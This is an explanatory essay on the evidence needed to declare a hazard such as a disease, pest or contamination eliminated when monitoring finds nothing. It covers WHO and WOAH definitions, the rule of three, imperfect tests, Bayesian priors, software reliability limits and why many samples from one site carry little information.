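# Evidence standards for declaring a hazard eliminated when monitoring data are sparse or come from one site

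## What it means to declare a hazard eliminated

Governments and international bodies sometimes have to rule that a hazard is gone, for example that a country is free of a cattle disease, that a fruit fly no longer breeds in a valley, or that the soil under an old factory is safe to build on. The best-known such ruling came on 9 December 1979, when the twenty members of a global commission signed a certificate in Geneva declaring smallpox eradicated, a little over two years after the last natural case, in Somalia. After such rulings, vaccination stops, borders reopen to livestock, or families move back in. Yet the evidence is largely a zero result, meaning a set of tests, samples or searches that recorded no instance of the hazard. Often the tests are few or all come from one place. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem when they run a model through a fixed set of test prompts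 and record no harmful behaviour.

The more likely a search was to find a hazard if it was present, the more strongly a failure to find it suggests that the hazard is absent. In a hypothetical district, forty villages each have their own well. Some years ago, a harmful bacterium in the water made people ill, so the district began treating all the wells. A health officer has since taken ten samples from one village's well, and the laboratory found the bacterium in none of them. She now has to advise whether the district can stop the treatment.

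### Control, elimination and eradication

People use "eliminated" for several different outcomes, and each requires different evidence. For tropical diseases, an advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) proposed definitions that appear in WHO's *Generic framework for control, elimination and eradication of neglected tropical diseases* (2016). The table shortens these definitions and adds what each would mean for the wells.

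| Term | Result required | Area | Afterwards | In the forty villages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Deliberate effort brings the disease down to "a locally acceptable level" | Any | Measures must continue | Few people fall ill, because the district keeps treating the water |
| Elimination as a public health problem | The disease meets a measurable target that WHO sets | Country | Measures continue, to hold the target or go further | Cases stay below a fixed number a year |
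| Elimination of transmission | New infections fall to zero, with minimal risk of reintroduction (return from outside) | Country or region | Measures against a return may continue | Nobody catches the bacterium, though a traveller could bring it back |
| Eradication | Permanent zero, with no remaining risk of reintroduction | World | Measures can stop | The bacterium infects nobody anywhere |

WHO also uses a different term for documenting each result: validation for elimination as a public health problem, verification for elimination of transmission, and certification for eradication.

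Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, reported a similar scale from a 1997 workshop of specialists. He drew the practical line at eradication, because only then can a health service stop all its measures. He also distinguished eliminating a disease from eliminating the infection that causes it, and gave neonatal tetanus as an example of the former. The distinction matters when interpreting a zero result. If every household in the district boils its water, a year can pass without a sick villager even though forty wells are contaminated.

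Reduction below a limit is the outcome that outsiders most easily misread. The Carter Center, the American charity that hosts the International Task Force for Disease Eradication, describes such limits as arbitrarily defined and gives the example of leprosy, for which the limit is one case per 10,000 people. A country of 50 million could stay within that limit with almost 5,000 cases. Wondmeneh, a medical and public health student at Washington University in St. Louis, warned that the phrase "as a public health problem" can make people believe a disease has vanished when many cases remain.

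The terms also have different meanings in different fields. A group at a 1998 conference in Atlanta, whose definitions the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published, wanted to drop "elimination" and speak of eradication within a defined region. Plant-health officials already use "eradication" this way. Under the International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC), the treaty that governs plant pests in trade, eradication means applying official measures to eliminate a pest from an area, according to the IPPC Secretariat's *Explanatory document on ISPM 5 (Glossary of Phytosanitary Terms)* (2025). A country can therefore eradicate a beetle that still thrives across the border. In the same glossary, eradication is one form of "control".

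### "We found none", "the rate is below x" and "there is none"

People tend to confuse three statements once a press release has gone out. "We found none" describes the test results. An officer who tests ten bottles of water and finds no contamination can say this about those bottles with complete confidence, whatever is in the rest of the water. "The rate is below x" is an inference from those tests to something larger, and it holds only at some level of confidence and under some assumptions about how good the tests were. "There is none" is a claim about the world, and sampling can't establish it unless it covers everything and the test never misses.

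The *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), which sets the rules for trade in livestock, defines freedom from a disease as its absence. But according to the Code, scientific methods cannot establish absence with absolute certainty. To be declared free, a country therefore has to show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the infection, if present at all, affects less than a specified proportion of the animals. Epidemiologists call that proportion the design prevalence.

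A country can lose its free status on much less evidence than it needed to gain it. Unless the chapter on a particular disease provides otherwise, WOAH treats evidence of infection at any level as enough to invalidate the claim. Suppose a country has 5,000 herds and designs its survey to detect infection in 1 percent of them. The survey could easily miss ten infected herds, or 0.2 percent. If a vet finds one of the ten a year later, the country loses its free status even though the survey was done properly, because it was not designed to detect infection at such a low level.

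In plant health, the word "free" covers two of the three statements. Under the IPPC Secretariat's wording, an inspector may call a consignment "free from" a pest when it holds none "in numbers or quantities that can be detected" by the official procedures, which is very nearly "we found none". A "pest free area" is one where scientific evidence demonstrates that the pest is absent, which is "there is none". The Secretariat shows some unease about how people read inspection results, noting that inspectors usually look at samples, so a pest found in one shipment has probably entered undetected in others.

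The well example shows how much these statements can differ. "The laboratory did not detect the bacterium in ten samples" is true. "Fewer than x in every hundred samples from this well would contain it" may be true, but x has to be calculated, and with only ten samples it is uncomfortably large. "The district's water is clean" further assumes that the bacterium is absent rather than rare, and that all forty wells are like the one tested.

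### What a test can miss, and what a sample stands for

Detection probability is the chance that one test or search finds the hazard where it is present. Suppose the laboratory detects the bacterium in nine of every ten bottles that contain it. If the bacterium washes into the well only after heavy rain, and the officer filled all ten bottles during one dry week, her chance of finding it was still close to zero. She can measure how often the laboratory misses the bacterium by sending in some bottles to which she has added it herself (positive controls), but this does not test whether she sampled the well at the right time.

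Inspections can miss a hazard that is present. According to WOAH, a slaughterhouse inspector's chance of noticing a diseased carcass depends on factors including the speed of the line, the lighting, and the number, training and independence of the staff. Wondmeneh noted that officials who wait for patients or farmers to report illness miss infections without symptoms. A declaration therefore depends on surveillance sensitivity, which is the chance that the whole monitoring system would find the hazard if it were present at a stated level. WOAH calls this "confidence", which can confuse readers who know the word from statistics.

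A false positive is a test result that reports the hazard where it is absent. Even a test that clears 99 percent of clean samples will give about ten false positives per thousand, which is a serious nuisance if a single positive voids the whole claim. Laboratories deal with this by confirming suspicious results with a second, stricter test, but counting a case only when both tests are positive means missing more true cases. If two independent tests each detect 90 percent of true cases, both will be positive in only 81 percent.

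The target population is everything the declaration is meant to cover, whether or not anyone sampled it. For the officer, this is all the water that people will drink from all forty wells, in every season. Her samples come from a much smaller part of that water. WOAH requires anyone who generalizes from a part to the whole to justify doing so, based on how the disease spreads and how well the part represents the rest. Slaughterhouse records are often unrepresentative, because the animals sent to slaughter are mostly of certain ages and from certain regions.

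A site is a place or source, such as the village well, whose samples resemble one another more than they resemble samples from elsewhere. WOAH notes that infection usually clusters in particular herds, pens within a building, or farms within a group, and contamination presumably clusters in particular wells too. Ten bottles from one well can therefore provide little more evidence about the whole district than a single bottle.

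A clean result from a single well is stronger evidence about the whole district if the well was chosen because it lies lowest in the valley, where contaminated water from the other villages would collect first, than if it was chosen because it is near the road. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) allows this kind of targeted sampling but asks for evidence of how much greater the risk is at the chosen site. In practice, that evidence may be the hardest part to obtain.

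### The two errors and who pays for them

When monitoring does not detect a hazard, an official can err by declaring it eliminated while it is still present (a false declaration) or by keeping control measures running after it has gone (needless continued control).

After a false declaration, the district stops treating the water, and some of the villagers who drink it fall ill. In trade, a false declaration harms farmers in the importing country, whose animals or crops catch the disease. Programmes suffer too. Dowdle listed lost credibility, wasted resources and health workers' loss of self-confidence among the consequences of a failed eradication campaign.

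Unnecessary controls use money that could do more good elsewhere. Ending vaccination and quarantine against smallpox saved the world more than US$1 billion a year, according to Wondmeneh, so each year of unnecessary delay would have cost about that much. Exporters lose sales when a foreign market stays closed to healthy cattle, and taxpayers in the district pay for chlorine for forty clean wells.

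A false declaration tends to be discovered eventually because somebody gets sick. Needless control produces no such event, so it can go on for decades without anyone having to answer for it, which gives a cautious official a reason to continue. Financial pressure favors stopping. Wondmeneh described how the cost of preventing each further case climbs steeply as cases become rare, while donors tire and communities lose interest. She also observed that the last pockets of infection are the hardest to reach, in remote or migratory communities or where health services are thin. Together, these observations imply that the pressure to declare is greatest at about the point where the probability of detection is lowest.

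The harm from a false declaration depends on what people do next. WHO tells countries to continue surveillance after validation or verification, and everyone involved to treat the status as reversible. A mistake at this stage can be caught while measures are still running. After eradication is declared, the measures end, so a mistake would leave the world without defences. WHO's procedure reflects this difference. Reviewers routinely visit countries for eradication, but otherwise visit only when they ask to.

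### Who has to prove what

Ten clean samples do not establish whether the hazard is present or absent, so officials must presume one or the other until the data show otherwise. Every standard contains one of these presumptions, though not always explicitly, and the choice determines who must collect evidence.

Under its procedure for tropical diseases, WHO presumes that a disease is still present until the country shows otherwise. The country prepares a dossier, and within a year the reviewers either accept the claim or postpone the decision until the country supplies more evidence. The reviewers never have to show that the disease is still there, so if the dossier contains too little evidence, the old status remains.

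Trade law places duties on both exporting and importing countries. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health is reproduced in *Introducing the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Under the agreement, an exporting country that claims a disease-free area must supply evidence that the area is free and likely to remain so, and must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. In a dispute over the European Union's pig exports to Russia, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a panel reviewing this duty should ask only whether the evidence was sufficient in "nature, quantity, and quality" for the importer's authorities to reach a decision. The importer may not maintain a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, it may adopt a provisional measure, but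 it must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time.

Animal-health rules also contain a presumption of absence, called historical freedom. WOAH lets a country count as free of a disease without any survey aimed at it if the disease has not occurred for at least 25 years and several other conditions are met. For at least the past ten years, the law must have required people to report the disease, an early warning system and import controls must have been in place, and nobody may have vaccinated against the disease. The infection must not be known to be established in wildlife, and the disease must be likely to produce recognisable signs. A country might otherwise go 25 years without a reported case only because nobody was looking, and each of these conditions makes an outbreak either less likely to begin or more likely to be noticed.

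A single chapter can contain both presumptions. In its African swine fever chapter, as of June 2026, WOAH still offered countries the historical route. It asked countries that could not meet that route's conditions for a period of active surveillance without a case, normally three years.

For the officer, the district's presumption may matter more than the samples. If the district presumes that its wells are contaminated until someone shows otherwise, ten samples from one well don't change the status of the other thirty-nine, and treatment continues. If it presumes that treated wells are clean, it doesn't require even those ten samples.

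### Three questions for any declaration

The officer should be able to estimate, at least as a range, how likely the tests were to find the hazard if it was present. She can base this on the laboratory's results on positive controls and on how her sampling dates line up with the rainfall records. Without that estimate, her results apply only to the ten bottles tested, and she does not yet have a basis for a statement about the well.

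Assessing a declaration that a hazard has been eliminated requires knowing where the samples came from and what the declaration covers. If an investigator sampled one well but her declaration covers forty, she can narrow it to the village she tested, sample more wells, or explain why the one well represents the others.

The officer can find out what the officials presumed before the first test by asking what the district would have done if she had taken no samples.

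## What can be inferred from finding nothing

If an officer fills ten bottles from a well and finds the bacterium she is testing for in none of them, she has strong evidence against heavy contamination but hardly any against light contamination. If half of the bottles she could have filled contained the bacterium, she would draw ten clean ones about once in a thousand tries. If one in a hundred contained it, she would draw ten clean ones about nine times in ten.

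### The upper bound and the rule of three

To put a number on this, suppose that every sample has the same chance p of containing the hazard, that the test never misses, and that the samples are independent, so that one result does not change the odds for the next. (Samples from one site are often not independent, as the next section explains.) A single sample is then clean with probability 1 − p, and n samples are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the smaller this probability. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which it has dropped to 5 percent:

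(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 60 samples are all clean, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of positives is 4.9 percent. At any higher rate, a set of 60 samples would include at least one positive more than 95 percent of the time.

The shortcut p = 3/n gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3. For 60 samples, p is 5 percent. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The 3 comes from the choice of 95 percent confidence; for 99 percent confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

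*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, retells an example about a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors then gave a new dye to 167 patients and saw no reactions. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new dye's reaction rate at 1.8 percent, twelve times the old dye's rate. If the new dye were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the trial could not show that the new dye was safer.

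The shortcut overstates the bound when samples are few. For the officer's ten bottles, it gives 30 percent, while the exact figure is 26 percent. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), a response to Winkler and colleagues, Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7), which stays within about 1 percent of the exact figure even for very small samples. He misprinted the exact formula, with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, as Winkler's reply pointed out.

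The calculation can also be reversed to find how many clean results are needed to support a given tolerable rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the ratio log(0.05)/log(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the tolerable rate. Supporting a claim of "below 1 percent" therefore requires 299 consecutive clean results. The paper also gives an example of a real hazard going undetected, in which a hazard with a true rate of 1 in 200 has about a 0.7 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent trials.

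Readers tend to mistake the upper bound on a rate for an estimate of it. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson imagine a hospital that moves 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary wards and records no harm. The upper bound on the risk is 3 percent, but they stress that this is a worst case and that the most likely risk is much nearer zero. An estimate of exactly zero would be no better, since 100 patients cannot establish it. Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate, where n is the number of patients, which gives 0.4 percent here.

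A short run without events can be mistaken for evidence that a risk has fallen. In an example from Quigley and colleagues, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in a preventable death, and one hospital has no such deaths among 50 patients after changing its procedures. They estimate the hospital's new risk at 0.8 percent and interpret this as a reduction. But if the changes had no effect and the risk was still 1 percent, the hospital would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Those patients therefore provide very little evidence about whether the changes worked, whichever formula the hospital uses to estimate the risk.

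### When the test misses

If the laboratory detects the hazard in only half of the samples that contain it, each sample tests positive with probability 0.5p, where p is the probability that a sample contains the hazard. Sixty negative results limit 0.5p to 4.87 percent, so they limit p to about 9.7 percent. In general, the bound on p is the bound for a perfect test divided by the detection probability.

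If the detection probability is below 4.9 percent, the division gives more than 100 percent, so sixty negative results are compatible with every sample containing the hazard. The detection probability may have been this low during the officer's dry week.

The detection probability is usually an estimate. If an investigator sends a laboratory ten positive controls and it detects nine, the estimate is 90 percent, but the true probability could plausibly be as low as 61 percent. A cautious bound should use a value closer to 61 percent. Running more positive controls is often cheaper than collecting more field samples and can tighten the bound by nearly as much.

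### Small populations

The formula so far assumes an unlimited number of possible samples, but a herd of 40 cattle is finite. Suppose one animal is infected and a vet tests 20, chosen at random, with a perfect test. The infected animal is equally likely to be among the 20 she tested or the 20 she didn't, so she has a 50 percent chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, she would have to test 38 of the 40.

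If one of the 40 animals is infected, or 2.5 percent, the large-population formula gives 119 tests, nearly three times the number of animals. The vet needs fewer because she never tests the same animal twice, so each clean result leaves fewer animals that could be the infected one. The table gives the number of tests needed for 95 percent confidence with a perfect test.

| Infected animals in a herd of 40 | Share infected | Animals to test in this herd | Tests needed at the same share in a very large population |
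|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 38 | 119 |
| 2 | 5% | 31 | 59 |
| 4 | 10% | 21 | 29 |

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the design prevalence. A vet who aims to detect four infected animals can stop after 21 tests. But a clean result is then poor evidence that no animal is infected, because 21 tests would miss a single infected animal almost half the time.

A test that detects 90 percent of infected animals will miss a herd's only infected animal 10 percent of the time, even if the whole herd is tested, so a single round of testing cannot give 95 percent confidence of detecting it.

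If exactly one of a district's forty wells is contaminated and an officer picks one at random to test, she has a 39 in 40 chance of picking a clean one. Taking more samples from that well does not change this chance.

### The probability that the hazard is gone

An upper bound limits how common the hazard could be, but an official deciding whether to declare it eliminated would rather know how likely it is to be gone. Calculating that also requires a prior probability, which is an estimate of how likely the hazard was to be gone before considering the monitoring results.

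Suppose 1,000 regions have each finished a campaign against a cattle disease. The campaign worked in 500 of them, and in the other 500 the disease persists at or above the design prevalence. Inspectors survey every region with a surveillance sensitivity of 0.8, so they find the disease in 400 of the infected regions and miss it in 100. They find nothing in the 500 free regions, assuming a second test rules out any false positives. In total, they find nothing in 600 regions, of which 500 are free, so a region where they find nothing has a probability of freedom of 500/600, or 0.83.

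This is Bayes' theorem applied to absence. With q for the starting probability that the hazard is gone and S for the surveillance sensitivity, the probability after one zero result is:

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − S))

The probability that the hazard is absent, as calculated after one survey, becomes the starting probability for the next. The calculation is easier to follow in odds, because each survey that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the hazard is absent by 1/(1 − S), where S is the chance that a survey detects the hazard if it is present. When S is 0.8, the odds are multiplied by 5. Starting from even odds, three such surveys in a row raise them to 5 to 1, then 25 to 1, then 125 to 1, which are probabilities of 0.83, 0.96 and 0.99.

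| Starting probability of freedom | After one zero result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The multiplication assumes that each survey has an independent chance of finding the disease. If the inspectors skip the same mountain farms every year, and the disease is on those farms, the second and third surveys add almost no evidence. The multiplication also assumes that nobody brings the disease back between surveys.

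The table also shows why "95 percent confidence" differs from a 95 percent chance that the hazard is gone. If a region had an even chance of being free of the hazard before the survey, a zero result from a survey with a sensitivity of 0.95 raises that probability to 0.95, which makes the two easy to confuse. If the region had only a 10 percent chance, the same result raises it to 0.69.

### The dispute over the starting probability

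The starting probability has to come from outside the survey, and statisticians disagree about where. For a rate, the starting belief is a prior distribution, which spreads probability over all the values the rate might have. Winkler and colleagues used beta distributions, a flexible family that non-specialists can think of as imaginary earlier data. A beta prior with parameters *a* and *b* counts as much as having already seen *a* reactions among *a* + *b* patients. The 167 patients without a reaction are then added to the total number of patients.

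Many analysts try to stay neutral by using a "noninformative" prior. One common prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and its 95 percent limit is almost the same as the rule of three. Other priors that could equally be called neutral give much lower limits. With ten clean results, the limit ranges from 24 percent to practically zero across these priors. Winkler and colleagues added that these priors are symmetrical and so put half their weight on rates above 50 percent, although nobody believes the rate for a medical dye is that high.

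They remedied this by adding what doctors already knew to the calculation. They set the average expected risk of the new dye equal to that of the old one, 0.15 percent, and assumed a 95 percent chance that the new dye's risk was below 0.75 percent. After 167 patients without a reaction, the upper limit on the risk was 0.11 percent, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

The prior distribution fitted to those modest-sounding assumptions puts about 80 percent of its weight on risks below 1 in 10,000, so it implies before the first patient that the new dye is probably at least fifteen times safer than the old one. The two stated beliefs do not determine the prior's shape near zero, the region that matters most after a zero result. The limit never rose above 0.4 percent when the paper varied the strength of the prior, but the prior's average was kept at 0.15 percent throughout.

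Smith and his two co-authors also had a personal reason to distrust automatic caution. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The probability that she was ill depended on the test's false-alarm rate, and so far the test had given no false alarms. If the true rate was zero, she certainly had the disorder. The probability was 1.8 percent using the rule-of-three bound of about 1 in 4,300, and 5.3 percent using their own estimate of 1 in 14,000. Their earlier article, *The First Positive*, shows that raising the false-alarm rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cuts the probability of illness from 100 percent to 4.9 percent.

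An upper bound on a hazard's rate is cautious only when the danger is that the true rate is higher. That is the case for a regulator deciding whether to stop treating wells. It may not be for an official who uses the same bound in a further calculation, because a "conservative" bound can make a sick child look less likely.

Browne's letter defended investigators who are unwilling to use a prior but still need a bound. In the other letter, Eddings objected that noninformative priors present ignorance as probability. He preferred to report how well each possible rate explains the data and let readers choose their own cutoff, although he agreed that decisions call for realistic priors. The authors replied that the numbers are usually used to make decisions, and that experimenters with a small sample are obliged to think about the prior. They wanted experimenters to commit to one, then show how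 much the answer changes under reasonable alternatives.

That is good advice for a single decision-maker, but in official declarations the party asking for the declaration often supplies the prior, and an exporter has a strong incentive to start from 0.9. The rule of three leaves less room for favorable assumptions, which may be why regulators accept its inefficiency. A regulator who accepts a prior can ask for the whole column of the table above and check whether the decision would still hold in the most pessimistic row that the evidence allows.

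### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People usually credit the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to the astronomers Carl Sagan or Martin Rees, although a missionary, William Wright, had used a version of it by 1888. Bayes' theorem shows when it holds. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the hazard is absent by 1/(1 − S), where S is the probability that monitoring would have detected the hazard if it were present. If nobody looked, or if they looked only where they could not have detected the hazard, S is zero, so the odds do not change and the saying holds exactly.

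The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong whenever a search's sensitivity, S, is above zero, though the evidence may be slight. If the hazard is as likely to be present as absent before the search, finding nothing raises the probability that it is absent to 51 percent when S is 0.05 and to 95 percent when S is 0.95. An official who cites the saying to dismiss the second result is ignoring good evidence. Because S depends on the level of the hazard, the same ten bottles from the officer's well can be good evidence against heavy contamination and very weak evidence against light contamination.

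A zero result cannot be evidence that the hazard is present if a positive result would also have been evidence that it is. The probability before a search is an average of the probabilities that would follow each outcome, so the two outcomes cannot both raise it. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of enemy subversion on the west coast was "the most ominous sign" of all. If there had been sabotage, he would surely have taken that as evidence of a hidden network too.

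The argument from ignorance, a name that probably goes back to John Locke, is the fallacy of concluding that something is true because nobody has proved it false. An example is "Nobody has shown that the wells are contaminated, so they are clean." The argument becomes reasonable if we add the premise that somebody would probably have found the contamination if it existed. The conditions that the World Organisation for Animal Health attaches to historical freedom from a disease, such as compulsory reporting and an early warning system, supply evidence that the disease would probably have been found if it were present.

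A district can presume that its wells are clean and act as it would if it had established that they were. A court does much the same when it acquits a defendant because the prosecution failed to prove its case, without finding the defendant innocent. The district goes wrong only if it later reports its presumption as a finding.

### Very rare hazards

By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a single event. Running one trial a minute without a break, that would take nearly six years. (*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a related limit for AI systems, which a later section covers.) Some hazards need a much stricter limit. Aviation rules call for catastrophic failure conditions in civil aircraft to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of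 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that testing cannot come close to showing that aircraft control software meets such a target. They calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge of it should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours, the observer would first have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

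Fixing faults as they appear tends to leave the rare ones in place, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

An observer could begin with more than ignorance, and most of their article deals with that possibility:

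- A good record with earlier products helps less than engineers tend to think. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), starting from ignorance. Ten successes leave a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short.
- Several teams can write separate versions of a program so that one covers for another's mistakes. In experiments the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.
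- A mathematical proof can contain an error, and it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

Combining all this with a long failure-free test gives a better result than testing alone, but they judged the improvement not dramatic. They preferred to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines followed this approach by not allowing safety-critical software to be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time the plant calls on it. About 30,000 failure-free trials can support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

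Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and on how much evidence people are able to collect. They were correcting some later writers, who had cited the article as setting a fixed limit, but they still thought its basic message was sound. They noted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, though people could then doubt whether the simulation and the program that marks the results are correct. Requirements had meanwhile become harder to meet. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion, a hundred times stricter than its predecessor's. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful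 case but probably not in every case.

The most promising reply starts from the probability that a program has no faults at all, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves came to emphasise. Such a program never fails, however long it runs. A fault-free program is then comparable to a disease-free region, and running time without failure is comparable to surveys that find no disease. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this idea to aircraft. A manufacturer may have only about 1,000 test flights, while the finished fleet will make tens of millions, so testing cannot support a claim about the fleet's whole life. But the regulator initially needs confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

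How much this helps again depends on the prior. To avoid relying on an optimistic one, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let an assessor state only the beliefs she can defend, then find the least favourable prior consistent with them. Suppose she is 90 percent confident that a program has no faults and has no idea how often it would fail if it had some. Their formula then gives at least a 97 percent chance that the program will survive as many further uses as it already has. If she is 50 percent confident, the chance is at least 83 percent. An observer who started from ignorance would put it at 50 percent.

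In the worst case, a faulty program has a failure rate that gave it slightly less than an even chance of surviving the tests so far. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would do little harm in the next period. The method still assumes that trials are independent, and the paper cites earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results considerably.

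The 90 percent figure is the weak point. By Littlewood and Strigini's own formula, a developer could justify it with eight earlier products that all turned out to be fault-free, but someone would first have to solve the same problem for each of those eight by establishing that it was fault-free.

The prior can change how many miles of testing self-driving cars need. The RAND Corporation calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed to show with 95 percent confidence that such cars kill no more often than human drivers. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to a human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. With favourable but defensible prior beliefs, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reduced the requirement to 69 million miles. The reduction holds only if no deaths occur. In a scenario with 43 deaths, the same approach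 required 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods.

More recent work tries to reuse such evidence in a new setting, such as when a car moves to a new city. In a worked example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor begins with 80 percent confidence, and 200 clean driving scenarios from the new setting raise it to 84 percent. A further 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raise it to 90 percent, but more of them would hardly raise it further. That ceiling depends partly on her initial beliefs.

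## Why many samples from one site count for little

The rule of three treats every sample as a separate draw from the whole target population, so 300 clean samples put the upper bound on the hazard's rate at 1 percent. But if all 300 samples come from one well, they are more or less the same water tested 300 times, so the 1 percent bound does not hold for the other wells.

### Clustering and the design effect

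Samples from one site tend to agree because they share soil, staff or a source of infection. Statisticians measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when two samples from the same site are no more alike than two from different sites, and 1 when every sample from a site gives the same result.

If a single result has variance σ², the average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. When the results are correlated, each one also shares some of its variation with the other m − 1, and the variance of the average rises to:

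(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The second factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, where m is the number of samples per site. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry the same information.

Suppose ρ, the correlation between samples from the same site, is 0.1. For 300 samples from one site, the design effect is 30.9, so they carry as much information as about 10 independent samples. For 10 samples from each of 30 sites, the design effect is 1.9, and the 300 samples carry as much information as 158 independent ones. Even 3,000 samples from the single site would be equivalent to only about 10, because one site can never contribute more than 1/ρ independent samples.

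| ρ | Effective size of 300 samples from one site | Effective size of 10 samples from each of 30 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 55 |

With these effective sizes and ρ at 0.1, the formula for the upper bound gives 27 percent for the single site and 1.9 percent for the thirty sites. These figures are approximate because the design effect describes how much an average varies, while the bound depends on the probability that every sample is clean. That probability can differ greatly between two regions with the same ρ.

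In one such region, the rate varies smoothly from site to site (following a beta distribution), and 300 clean samples from one randomly chosen site put an upper limit of about 9 percent on the region's average rate. In another, some sites are entirely clean and the rest all have the same rate. The limit is then about 66 percent, because the investigator may have happened to choose one of the few clean sites. If she instead gets 10 clean samples from each of 30 sites, the limits for the two regions are 1.4 and 1.5 percent. The pattern she assumes therefore barely affects the limit from thirty sites, but it largely determines the limit from one.

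One site is not enough to estimate ρ, which compares the differences between sites with the differences within them. Even thirty sites are not enough if every sample is clean, because there are no differences to compare. In either case, the value has to come from other data, such as an earlier survey of the same region, done when the hazard was common.

A value of ρ borrowed from an earlier survey may be too low. Suppose the hazard turns up in half of the samples at any site that has it. When four-fifths of sites have it, ρ is 0.17. After a campaign has reduced that to one site in twenty, ρ is 0.49. Using the value from before the campaign would therefore overstate how informative the later samples are.

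### Sites that nobody sampled

A second calculation does not need ρ. Suppose a tenth of the wells in a large region contain the bacterium. An officer who picks one well at random has a 90 percent chance of picking a clean one, however many bottles she fills there. If she picks k wells, the chance that all are clean is 0.9^k. That is 5.2 percent for 28 wells and 4.7 percent for 29, so she needs 29 wells for 95 percent confidence.

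In the district of forty wells, a tenth is four wells, and she would need to test only 21 because she never picks the same well twice. Both figures assume that she always finds the bacterium in a well that contains it. If her samples detected it in such a well only 40 percent of the time, the number she needs to test would rise from 29 to 74. Livestock surveys allow for both kinds of miss, within a herd and between herds, as the next section describes.

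### The assumption that links one place to another

A zero result puts an upper limit on the hazard's rate in the place the samples came from. It provides no information about anywhere else unless the investigator assumes how the two places are related. Both calculations above assume that she picked her sites at random from the whole target population. If she picked the wells nearest the road, neither calculation applies to the wells in the hills.

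A shared mechanism can support inferences from one site to others. If all forty wells draw on one underground reservoir and the bacterium can enter only through that reservoir, a clean well is good evidence that its neighbours are clean too. The officer would have to rule out other ways in, such as a cracked well cover that lets dirty surface water into one village's well while the reservoir stays clean.

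Another approach is to sample the worst place on purpose. If the officer knows that no other well has a higher rate than the one she tested, her upper bound for that well applies to all of them. Usually she has much weaker knowledge, only that her well is more likely than the others to be contaminated. Suppose exactly one of the forty wells is contaminated, and hers is ten times as likely to be contaminated as each of the others. The chance that she chose the contaminated well is then 10 in 49, or about 20 percent. To reach 95 percent, her well would have to be 741 times as likely as each of the others.

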